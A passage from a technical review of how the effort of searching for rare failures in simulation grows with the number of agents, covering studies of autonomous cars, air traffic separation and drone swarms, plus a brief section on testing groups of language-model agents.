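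For a car that relied on laser scans, 100,000 runs with the learned proposal estimated the probability of the rarest event with a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ for 100,000 plain runs. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs. Calculating from the plain-run figure, 600,000 plain runs would have given a standard error of about 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, lower than with the learned proposal.

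The result reversed for a car that steered by camera. Training took only 20,000 runs, and 50,000 further runs gave a standard error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ for the rarest event. The same total of 70,000 plain runs would have given about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. Whether a learned search is more efficient can therefore depend on how its training runs are counted, even with the same number of agents.

O'Kelly and colleagues never varied the number of cars, but the structure of their search suggests that adding a car would barely enlarge it. The search adjusts about 500 numbers, of which 404 are weights in the neural network that drives all the surrounding cars. Another car would add only four, two for its position and one each for its direction and speed. Because the surrounding cars share one network, the search can't make one driver reckless and another cautious. The search still learned to box in the tested car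 with the surrounding cars, and to make those behind it go 20% faster.

Newer studies tend to fix the number of adversaries. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses two adversarial vehicles, citing earlier work that found two sufficient for effective tests. With six possible behaviours each, two vehicles have 36 joint disturbances at each step, whereas five would have 7,776. But success with two adversaries is no evidence that failures requiring three are rare.

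*ScenePilot* (2026) keeps a single adversary and varies the surrounding traffic instead. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the average collision rate rose from 0.89 to 0.91 when 30 or 50 ordinary vehicles joined the scene. The adversary had been optimised without the extra traffic and was not retrained. The experiment shows that an attack found in an almost empty scene can still work in a crowded one, which is useful because searching the small scene takes less computation. It doesn't show how much computation a search in the crowded scene would take.

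The most direct claim about growth is in Zhou's University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. According to its abstract, search methods with a single learner struggle to produce complex accidents as the number of traffic participants increases, while methods with several learners do better but need more computing power. One would expect this from the size of the joint disturbance space, but the abstract gives no figures for either part of the claim.

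The table compares the studies with usable figures, including the left-turn experiment by Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer. Only Koren and colleagues report the cost of a search at more than one value of k.

| Study | Agents present, n | Controlled agents, k | Method | Budget | Result | Cost reported against k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2; 3 | 2; 3 | Tree search | 2,000; 1,000 runs per search | 18; 25 of 100 searches succeed | No |
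| Koren and colleagues | 2; 3 | 1; 2 | Tree search | Until a collision | 4.91 million; 16.1 million calls | Yes, two values |
| Koren and colleagues | 2; 3 | 1; 2 | Reinforcement learning | Until the solution settles | 800,000; 1 million calls | Yes, two values |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | 6 | 5 | Cross-entropy method | 500,000 training runs and 100,000 for the estimate (laser-guided car) | 3–10 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling | No, one value |
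| Wachi, simple world | 2; 4 | 1; 3 | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Not compared | 95.6%; 99.2% of runs fail | No |
| Wachi, driving | 2; 3 | 1; 2 | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Not compared | 78.1%; 84.5% of runs fail | No |
| Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer | 2; 5 | 1; 4 | Dynamic programming, with learned weights for five cars | No total given | 16.7%; 22.2% of runs fail | No |
| *ScenePilot* | 30 or 50 vehicles added | 1 | One optimised adversary | No new training | Collision rate rises from 0.89 to 0.91 | No, k fixed |

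## Experiments with ten or more agents

Some experiments simulate many agents but search over the behavior of only a few. Guo and colleagues simulate 30 aircraft in each run but control at most five of them, and one search for failures in swarms of up to 15 drones disturbs a single drone at a time. Such experiments can show whether a search still finds failures in a crowded simulation, but they provide less evidence about the effect of controlling many agents.

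### Thirty aircraft, up to five of them controlled

Guo and colleagues tested a neural network that keeps airliners apart by giving them speed instructions. In their simulated airspace, two routes cross once. The aircraft can't leave their routes, so the search can disturb a controlled aircraft only through its speed. Every 12 seconds, each controlled aircraft receives an instruction to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, so with five in the airspace at once, there are 3⁵ = 243 joint disturbances at each step.

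The search trains one neural network and gives a copy to each controlled aircraft. Each copy chooses among three commands for its own aircraft, so the search never has to compare all 243 combinations. The network learns from the combined experience of all the controlled aircraft. The simulator picks different aircraft to control in each training run, so the network can't memorise the order in which they arrive.

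Each controlled aircraft earns a reward of 1 when its nearest neighbour is less than 3 nautical miles away, a smaller reward between 3 and 10 miles, and nothing beyond that. The reward has no likelihood term, so the search is designed to cause as many failures as possible, however improbable the commands. A failure is a *conflict*, which in this study means that two aircraft have come too close, not that they are predicted to.

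The table compares the learned policy with random speed commands over 200 runs per setting.

| Controlled aircraft | Failed aircraft per run, learned policy | Failed aircraft per run, random commands | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 1.02 |

Random commands caused roughly one aircraft failure per controlled aircraft, whether there were one, two or five. The learned policy's rate fell from about two failures per controlled aircraft to about one as the number of controlled aircraft rose to five. Taken alone, these results suggest that learning loses its advantage over random commands as more aircraft are controlled.

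One possible explanation is that a ceiling on the failure count limited the learned policy's advantage with one or two controlled aircraft, but not with five. A controlled aircraft leaves the test after its first conflict, and a conflict with a tested aircraft adds two failed aircraft to the count, so each controlled aircraft can directly account for at most about two failures. With one controlled aircraft, the learned policy came close to this limit, at 1.84, which means that the aircraft got into a conflict in about 92% of runs. With five, the limit is about ten, and the learned policy reached only 4.97.

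Conflicts between two controlled aircraft accounted for only 0.16 failed aircraft per run with the learned policy, compared with 0.40 under random commands.

A third possibility is that training went badly in this one setting. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the other aircraft cut off from communication, so that they received no information about their neighbours and held a constant speed. The next table gives estimates, based on both experiments, of how often a controlled aircraft got into a conflict with an aircraft the search did not control. The estimates assume that each such conflict involves only those two aircraft. The first figure in each cell is for the learned policy and the second for random commands.

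| Aircraft without communication | 1 controlled | 2 controlled | 5 controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92%; 52% | 88%; 47% | 50%; 45% |
| 1 | 91%; 55% | 50%; 52% | 76%; 41% |
| 2 | 90%; 50% | 89%; 45% | 81%; 43% |
| 5 | 90%; 56% | 89%; 50% | 63%; 43% |
| 10 | 90%; 55% | 86%; 48% | 83%; 41% |

The learned policy clearly beat random commands in 13 of the 15 settings and did about as well in the other two, one with two controlled aircraft and one with five. In the five-aircraft setting, cutting off a single aircraft raised the learned policy's total from 5.30 to 9.11 failures per run, although conflicts involving that aircraft added only 0.98. Under random commands, the total barely changed, from 5.20 to 5.56. An unsuccessful training run would explain this better than a general limit at five aircraft, but the paper reports no repeated training runs that could test this explanation.

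Apart from the two weak settings, the learned policy's success rate was 86–92% with one or two controlled aircraft and 63–83% with five. Random commands also became somewhat less effective per aircraft, so part of this decline is probably unrelated to learning. For example, several controlled aircraft may be chasing the same target.

Most of these failures have an interaction order of one, because one aircraft that ignores the rules can cause a conflict alone. Conflicts between two tested aircraft are more interesting, because the search can cause them only indirectly. Without communication loss, they made up less than a tenth of the learned policy's total. In nine of the 12 settings with communication loss, the learned policy caused more of them than random commands did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to cooperation encouraged by the shared training. But the reward depends only on each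 aircraft's distance to its nearest neighbour. A controlled aircraft gets no credit for pushing two others together, so these conflicts may be a side effect.

Failures were also too common for the experiment to measure search effort. If a single aircraft with random commands gets into a conflict in about half of all runs, the first failure takes about two runs to find on average. With five such aircraft acting independently, about 95% of runs would contain a failure, and finding the first would take close to one run on average. The paper doesn't report time to first failure, but at these rates even an excellent search could save only about one run. Measuring search effort would require a safer system or a stricter definition of failure, such as a conflict between two tested aircraft.

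In another experiment, all 30 aircraft ran the tested system, and Guo and colleagues searched for harmful minimum and maximum airspeeds that applied to every aircraft. The worst combination caused 5.40 failed aircraft per run, close to the 5.30 caused by the five learned adversaries in the first experiment. The worst randomly chosen speed limits caused 2.60. The comparison with the learned adversaries favors the speed-limit search, because 5.40 is the highest value from many attempts and 5.30 is an average. Still, changing two numbers that affect every aircraft can be as damaging as giving separate commands to five of them, and the number of possible speed limits doesn't grow with the number of aircraft.

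A combined search chose the minimum airspeed and whether to control one, two or five aircraft. It produced 7.00 failed aircraft per run, compared with 4.80 for random choices, but several times it got stuck at settings that were only locally the worst. Combining shared settings with individual disturbances can evidently find more failures than searching either alone, but the study doesn't report how much training this took.

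### From two aircraft to dense traffic

Failures are much rarer in simulations of free flight, where onboard systems keep aircraft apart without air traffic controllers. *Final Report on Monte Carlo speed-up studies* (Blom and Bakker, 2011) compares plain random sampling with splitting on one free-flight design. The simulator includes pilots' reaction times, navigation errors and equipment failures. Both methods draw these disturbances for every aircraft from the disturbance model, and splitting uses distances between aircraft as its levels.

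They used three scenarios:

- Two aircraft start about 320 km apart and fly straight at each other.
- Eight aircraft start on a circle about 320 km across, each heading for the opposite side.
- Aircraft fly in random directions through dense traffic.

The table gives the computing time on the same two workstations. A *particle* is a simulated run that splitting can copy or discard. The figures for dense traffic come from a version of the design with a larger required separation.

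| Scenario | Plain sampling | Splitting | Method that measured rarer events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 28 million runs, 12 hours | 10 × 80,000 particles, 1 hour | Splitting |
| Eight aircraft | 14 million runs, 207 hours | 12 × 15,000 particles, 7.5 hours | Plain sampling |
| Dense traffic | 110,000 runs, 31 hours | 24 × 10,000 particles, 64 hours | Splitting |

With two aircraft, the smallest probability estimated by splitting was 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Blom and Bakker calculate that plain sampling would need 70 billion runs to estimate it about as accurately, which would take about 3.5 years on their computers. Splitting took an hour, so they put the speed-up at 30,000 times. An event this rare would occur about ten times in 70 billion runs, giving a relative error of roughly 30%.

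With eight aircraft, splitting lost its advantage over plain sampling. But plain sampling had almost 28 times as much computing time, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that splitting works less well with more agents. Blom and Bakker attribute the loss to computer memory. The saved state of every particle includes each aircraft's information about the others' planned routes, and each computer needed 40 gigabytes of memory for this scenario. Plain sampling doesn't need to store these states, so a tester can always add more runs.

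The splitting algorithm also changed between the two scenarios. The simulator has about 10¹¹⁰ combinations of discrete conditions, such as whether a receiver works or a pilot has noticed a warning. For two aircraft, the algorithm sorted these combinations into a few broad groups and kept thousands of particles in each, so that rare equipment failures stayed in the sample. This version did not yet work for more than two aircraft, and the eight-aircraft search used a simpler version without groups.

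The grouped version is hard to extend because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of aircraft. If each aircraft's equipment is either working or broken, two aircraft have four combinations and eight have 256. At 10,000 particles per combination, eight aircraft would need 2.56 million particles, about 14 times as many as the search used. If the aircraft are interchangeable, the tester can instead group runs by how many aircraft have broken equipment, which gives nine groups and requires 90,000 particles.

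With plain sampling, a run took about 1.5 milliseconds of computing time with two aircraft and about 53 milliseconds with eight (calculated from the totals). Both scenarios cover about the same flight time, but the computing time per run grew about 35-fold, while the number of aircraft grew fourfold and the number of pairs grew 28-fold. This is faster than the roughly linear growth found in many driving and robot simulators, probably because each aircraft has to plan around all the others.

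Blom and Bakker wanted to know how the risk would change if the supporting equipment were 100 times more reliable. Instead of repeating the 207-hour simulation, they reused its results and counted each event caused by faulty equipment as one hundredth of an event. This is the same idea as the weights in importance sampling. It works as long as the original simulation produced enough of the failures that matter in the new design.

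### Eight aircraft and their copies

The dense-traffic scenario represents a practically unlimited airspace by simulating only eight aircraft in a box 62 nautical miles wide, surrounded on all sides by identical boxes. When an aircraft leaves through one wall, a copy enters through the opposite wall. The avoidance system must also account for the copies in neighbouring boxes.

This method keeps the number of simulated aircraft small at any size of airspace, but it doesn't keep computing time low. A dense-traffic run took about one second to compute, nearly 20 times as long as a run with eight aircraft on the circle, even though both kinds of run have the same number of simulated aircraft and cover about the same flight time.

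The copies also limit which failures can occur. If one pilot reacts late, that pilot's copies in every other box react late at the same moment, so a failure that needs nine aircraft to make different mistakes can't appear. A chain reaction that spreads beyond the box re-enters from the opposite side and reaches the aircraft that started it.

Blom and Bakker simulated traffic at about three times the density of a busy European sector in 2005, using the standard separation, 570,000 particles and 180 hours of computing time. No aircraft came within 2 nautical miles of the aircraft whose risk they were measuring. At six times the 2005 density, an aircraft came that close in one particle. Their definition of a mid-air collision requires a horizontal distance of about 100 metres, so the study provides no direct estimate of collision risk in dense traffic.

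This result is encouraging for the design, but Blom and Bakker could not yet search for equipment failures in dense traffic, where they expect such failures to matter at some level. With two aircraft, the rarest events depended on equipment failures, and only the grouped version of splitting could find those events.

Splitting still helped in the dense-traffic runs with the larger separation. It took about twice the computing time of plain sampling and measured events about 50 times rarer. The speed-ups in the three scenarios don't show the effect of the number of aircraft alone, because the algorithm, the computing time and the traffic pattern also changed. Blom and Bakker recommend using both methods, with plain sampling for the more frequent events and for choosing the levels that splitting needs.

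### Drone swarms of 5, 10 and 15

Searches of simulated drone swarms come closest to measuring growth with n while keeping k fixed. In one set of experiments, a swarm had to fly past an obstacle to a destination, and the search added an error of 5 or 10 metres to one drone's position reading. A crash counted as a failure only if it happened to a different drone, so the disturbance had to spread through the swarm. No swarm crashed without a disturbance.

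Each swarm size and error size had 100 missions with random starting positions. One iteration is one simulated mission.

| Drones | Missions with a failure, 5 m error | Average iterations, 5 m error | Missions with a failure, 10 m error | Average iterations, 10 m error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 6.33 | 49% | 6.93 |
| 10 | 36% | 9.30 | 59% | 9.91 |
| 15 | 54% | 12.65 | 74% | 13.47 |

The average number of iterations about doubled when the swarm tripled in size, so it grew less than proportionally over this range, but three sizes aren't enough to identify the curve. For the smaller error, extrapolating from 5 and 10 drones gives 12.3 iterations for 15 drones if each drone adds the same number of iterations, and 13.7 if each multiplies the number by the same factor. The measured value, 12.65, lies between these two estimates. The measured value for the larger error also lies between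 its corresponding estimates.

A straight line through the results for 5 and 15 drones with the smaller error gives about 66 iterations for 100 drones, while an exponential curve through the same points gives about 4,600.

It is also unclear whether the averages include missions in which the search found nothing. If they cover all 100 missions, the number of iterations needed to find one failure is the total number of iterations divided by the number of missions with a failure. With the smaller error, this number falls from 30 for five drones to 26 for ten and 23 for 15. With the larger error, it rises from 14 to 17 and then 18. Finding a failure would then take about the same number of iterations in all three swarm sizes. If the averages cover only missions in which the search found a failure, they understate the iterations needed, most of all in small swarms, where most searches found nothing.

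The number of ways to pair a drone to disturb with another that could crash grows from 20 in a swarm of five drones to 90 with ten and 210 with 15. To avoid trying every pair, the search ran one simulation, estimated which drones influenced each other most, and started with the most promising pairs.

Failures also became easier to find because larger swarms were denser. The drones always started within the same 50-metre range, however many there were. Before any disturbance, at least one drone passed within 4 metres of the obstacle in about 20% of missions with five drones, 65% with ten and 98% with 15. The search's success rate might not rise if swarms spread out as they grow.

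The estimate of influence worked with only one of the two swarm control programs tested. With the other, the search found no failures, because most of the pairs it selected could not lead to one. A later version of the search simulates the effect of each drone on every other drone instead of estimating it. This version found failures in 28–94% of missions with the first program and 61–100% with the second. With the first program, it took on average 4.2 times as many iterations as the original search.

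A search can check every pair of drones in fewer runs than there are pairs, because one simulation with a disturbed drone can show how all the others react. The number of disturbed simulations can therefore grow in proportion to the number of drones, n, while the number of pairs grows as n². Disturbing two drones at once would take more simulations, since a swarm of 15 has 105 such combinations.

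The comparison with random testing covers only five-drone swarms. With the larger error, the original search found a failure in 49% of missions, taking about 7 iterations on average, while random testing found a failure in 8% of missions, taking about 20. Without the same comparison for 10 and 15 drones, we can't tell whether guided search becomes more or less useful as the swarm grows.

In another set of experiments, an intruding drone interfered with a swarm without hitting it. The researchers tested four control programs for 24 hours each. A mission failed if a swarm drone crashed or the mission took more than about twice its usual time.

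| Control program's task | Drones in the swarm | Failed missions found | Distinct failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to a destination | 4 | 1,554 | 20 |
| Coordinated search | 8 | 755 | 8 |
| Search by several groups | 10 | 287 | 6 |
| Search and rescue | 15 | 2,088 | 8 |

There is no clear trend with swarm size. The program and the mission length both change from row to row, with missions lasting from about 90 seconds for coordinated search to almost 30 minutes for the search by several groups. A guided search found about 26% more failures than random testing in the same time, a much smaller advantage than in the first set of experiments, possibly because failures were common.

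The search starts with one intruder and adds another only if the whole test finds nothing. Each extra intruder adds about 5% to the overhead, so ten would add about 50%, not counting the additional runs needed to find a failure that depends on several intruders acting together. *LiTelFuzz* (2024), a later tool that can also use more than one intruder, treats the large number of possible inputs as one of the two main difficulties in testing swarms, and uses robustness to guide its search.

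### Agents built on language models

Testing language-model agents one at a time isn't enough. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, because one agent's error can spread to others and grow. Their report concerns agents that a single organisation controls. For example, an agent that processes new employees might pass information to one that sets up computer accounts and another that arranges pay.

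Links like these could make a search much smaller. Thirty agents form 435 pairs, but if each exchanges messages with only three others, there are just 45 links to test. A cascade can also pass through a chain of agents, but with three links per agent there are at most 180 chains of four agents, compared with 27,405 possible groups of four. If the number of links per agent and the chain length stay fixed, the number of chains grows in proportion to the number of agents. Testing chains would still miss failures that don't travel along a link, such as an input that misleads every agent built on the same model.

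Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, starting with simulations. A tester could also add agents at each stage and measure how the time to first failure changes. Existing simulations with language models don't measure this. In those that Tang and colleagues studied, the type of simulation changed along with the number of agents, and *ScaleSim* measured only the cost of running up to 1,000 agents.

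### Which studies measured growth

Of the studies with usable figures, only the first set of drone-swarm experiments reports search effort at three swarm sizes with the same method and type of mission. It covers a threefold range of n and keeps k at one.

| Study | Agents present, n | Agents disturbed | What it measured at different sizes | Did it measure growth in search cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
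| Guo and colleagues | 30 | 1, 2 or 5 chosen by the search | Failed aircraft per run after training | No, training cost not reported |
| Blom and Bakker, encounters | 2; 8 | All, at random | Computing time and how rare an event each method could measure | Only the cost per run, at two sizes |
| Blom and Bakker, dense traffic | 8, plus copies | All, at random | How rare an event each method could measure at two densities | No, number of simulated aircraft fixed |
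| Drone swarms with a position error | 5; 10; 15 | 1 | Iterations and share of missions with a failure | Yes, for n at three sizes, but density also rose |
| Drone swarms with an intruder | 4; 8; 10; 15 | An intruder, with more added if needed | Failures found in 24 hours | No, a different control program at each size |
| Tang and colleagues | 10; 20 | None during the search for causes, which replaced actions with safe ones | How much each agent contributed to an extreme event | No |
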